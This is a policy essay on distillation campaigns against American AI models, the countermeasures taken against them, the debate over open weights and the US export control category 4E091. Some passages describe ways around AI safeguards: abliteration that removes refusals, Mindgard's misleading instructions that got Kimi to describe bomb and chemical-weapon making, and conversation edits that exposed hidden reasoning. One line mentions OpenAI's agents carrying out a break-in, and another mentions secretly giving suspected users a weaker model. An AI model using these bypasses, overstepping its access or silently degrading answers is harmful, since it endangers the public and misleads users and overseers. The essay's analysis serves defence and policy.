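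According to Anthropic, the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled model either. Anthropic also says it found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking work even if the copied answers contain little about those subjects. It has not given scores for these experiments, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is.

### The campaigns that American companies report

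OpenAI began raising concerns about distillation in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026 it told a House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Lawfare mentions that Google reported an attempt to copy Gemini with 100,000 queries.

Anthropic has published the most detail on distillation attacks. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven companies.

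| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
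| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | None | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The September total overstates how many answers the companies trained on, because they also used Claude for other work, such as grading answers and writing software for their research.

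Some exchanges came from the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the answers for training. It says DeepSeek did much the same to some people who used its models through coding tools. Forwarding would also save computing power for a company short of chips, because the answers would be generated on Anthropic's chips. It could distort test results too, since testers who used the company's online service, rather than downloaded weights, might unknowingly have been testing Claude.

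Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Anthropic says it traced accounts through payment methods, internet addresses and request data that matched the public profiles of the companies' staff.

### What the US agencies allege, and the replies

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

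Some details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period ended and seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also say that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 dates from June 2026 and K3 from July, so this data could have affected only the last part of K3's training.

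Moonshot told Chinese media that K3 improved because of design changes, not distillation, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed reported them. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a "deliberate attack on China's development", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

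There is good independent evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. But those documents don't show how much the leading Chinese models gained from it. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. Little evidence supports the estimate that distillation shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April that distilled models lack the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

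### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so copiers there usually go through resellers known as "transfer stations", which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Anthropic asks suspicious users to verify their identity and bans those who don't. That makes fake accounts more expensive but can't stop a company from buying records of honest users' conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records and that MiniMax set up its own reselling business behind a shell company, apparently to collect them.

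Detection programs look for patterns that ordinary customers rarely produce. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about one every 100 seconds from each account, day and night. But an honest company's automated software can produce similar patterns. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent. If its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but also flags one honest account in a thousand, it would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly 10,000 honest ones.

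Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest limiting the depth of reasoning for suspected copiers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer who is secretly given worse answers may rely on them and, unlike one who loses an account, doesn't know to complain. Identity checks are a fairer response when a customer is only under suspicion.

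Developers also hide the model's reasoning. Claude now shows customers only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic has also restricted how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, because copiers used such edits to expose the full reasoning. These measures make it harder for honest customers to see why the model made a mistake, and they leave outside researchers with less material for studying how models reason.

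These defences seem to have some effect. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. One developer's defences may therefore just move the copying to another developer, unless the companies share what they detect, as the agencies recommend.

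Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. The November listing of an Alibaba subsidiary was about chips. Listing a developer would stop it from buying the weaker American chips that Chinese companies can still get, but it wouldn't stop anonymous resellers from opening accounts.

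### The case for publishing weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the signatories' argument that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. For example, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer, safeguards on closed models blocked some of the work because it looked like an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models.

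The companies also argue that published weights make AI more transparent. Will DePue could look for traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models only because their developers had published the weights. Researchers can study how an open-weight model works internally. They can also keep an exact copy to repeat an experiment later, whereas a closed model may change or disappear when its developer updates the service.

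Open weights increase competition because anyone with enough chips can offer the same model. A hospital or a ministry can also run one on its own computers, without sending private records to another company or worrying that a foreign supplier will cut it off. If American companies released no open weights, many of those customers would choose Chinese models. The argument for selling American chips abroad is similar. Nvidia also has an interest in open weights, because it profits when more people run their own models, whichever country the models come from.

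### The case against

Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. One method, called abliteration, alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, and a search for the word on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models. Anthropic runs Claude on a service it oversees, so it could ban users who asked Claude for help that might support biological weapons. The developer of an open-weight model can't see such requests when people run the model on their own machines.

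Mindgard also got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to describe how to make bombs and chemical weapons by giving it misleading instructions, without changing the weights. Similar methods work on closed models, but the developer of a closed model can fix the weakness for every user at once, whereas people can keep using the old version of an open-weight model forever.

Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that open weights help people develop safeguards, writing that "it seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true". Anthropic loses customers to cheap open-weight models, so it may have a commercial motive for its position, but a publisher still can't recall a dangerous model after releasing its weights.

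The danger of publishing a model depends mostly on what it lets people do that they couldn't do already. Another model that can find a certain kind of software flaw adds little danger if attackers already have several, but the first open-weight model that could help a small group make a biological weapon would add much more. Governments could therefore leave most models alone and require independent tests before a developer publishes one of the most capable. The testers should remove the safeguards first, since some users will. Developers could also hold back a model with dangerous hacking skills for a few months while defenders use it to fix their systems. American rules wouldn't bind Chinese developers, however, so the benefit would be limited without an agreement between the two countries.

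### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models since Moonshot released Kimi K3. Singh quoted a source at a Chinese AI laboratory who thought Congress might make it illegal to download and deploy such models. CTB with Zhou Zhou found no general ban as of October, but did find bans on government purchases, along with efforts to strengthen American open-weight models.

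A purchasing ban is easy to justify because a government can choose its own suppliers, and a model might contain hidden weaknesses that tests miss. A ban on downloads is harder to defend. It would raise costs for the small American companies that use Chinese models because they are cheap, and it wouldn't stop criminals or users in other countries from copying the files. It would reduce the reward for distilling American models, since the copier couldn't legally sell the result in the United States, but it would also punish developers who hadn't distilled anything.

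### The short life of category 4E091

The US government has tried once to control AI weights as exports in their own right. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created category 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Running at half their peak speed, 25,000 H100 chips would take about three months to perform that many. A related foreign direct product rule extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology.

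The category exempted published weights, just as American export controls generally exempt published technology. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a closed model to many foreign data centres, but could have posted the same model online for everyone, including the Chinese army. Supporters could answer that developers rarely give away their most valuable models, and that controlling publication would have hurt research.

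The threshold also measured the computing used to train a model instead of the model's ability. If the estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 is right, the control would not have covered it. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, was trained with about 6% of the threshold amount. Distillation worsens this problem because it lets a developer reach a given ability with less computing of its own.

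The Trump administration had already declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule when BIS removed 4E091 and the related foreign direct product rule on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight note. More general laws still apply. Unpublished American technology not listed in any category can usually be exported without a licence, but exporters need one to send it to an embargoed country such as Cuba or Iran, to most organisations on the Entity List, or to anyone they know will use it for certain purposes, such as nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. BIS can also require a licence by writing to a particular company, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Treasury sanctions forbid many dealings with people and organisations on the Treasury's own lists, and stealing weights remains a crime under trade-secret and computer-crime law.

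Outside those cases, an American developer seems free to put unpublished weights in a Saudi data centre, or even sell them to an unlisted Chinese company that can't buy the chips used to train them. American developers have strong commercial reasons not to sell their best weights, but the lack of rules on where they store them is a gap. A licence requirement for storing the most capable closed models in certain countries would be narrower than 4E091. It could depend on a model's results in tests of dangerous abilities, instead of the number of operations used to train it.

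### An experiment on copied models

Government testers could measure how much of a model's ability can be copied from its answers by distilling an American model, with its developer's permission. They would start with several copies of the same open-weight model. One copy would get as much further training as the others, but none of it from the American model. The rest would be trained on 100,000, 1 million, 10 million or 100 million exchanges with the American model. At each size, one copy would be trained on only the final answers, another on the summaries of reasoning that customers see, and a third on the full reasoning. The testers would then give every copy private tests, including some on subjects that the exchanges didn't cover, and calculate the share of the gap with the American model that each had closed, as in the table of DeepSeek's results.

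Suppose student models that saw only summaries closed 80% of the gap after a million exchanges. Protecting the weights of a publicly sold model would then preserve only a fifth of its advantage, plus the months that copying takes, and developers would have to spend more on preventing distillation. If the students closed only 20% of the gap after 100 million exchanges, stolen weights would be worth far more than copied answers, and distillation would probably explain little of China's progress. The testers should report hacking and biological skills separately, because a copy that is weaker overall could still be dangerous in either.

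The experiment would not weaken the case for guarding models that the public can't use. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it keeps from general release. A rival that can't query a model has to steal its weights or develop the same abilities independently, so securing weights matters most in the months before a developer releases a model.
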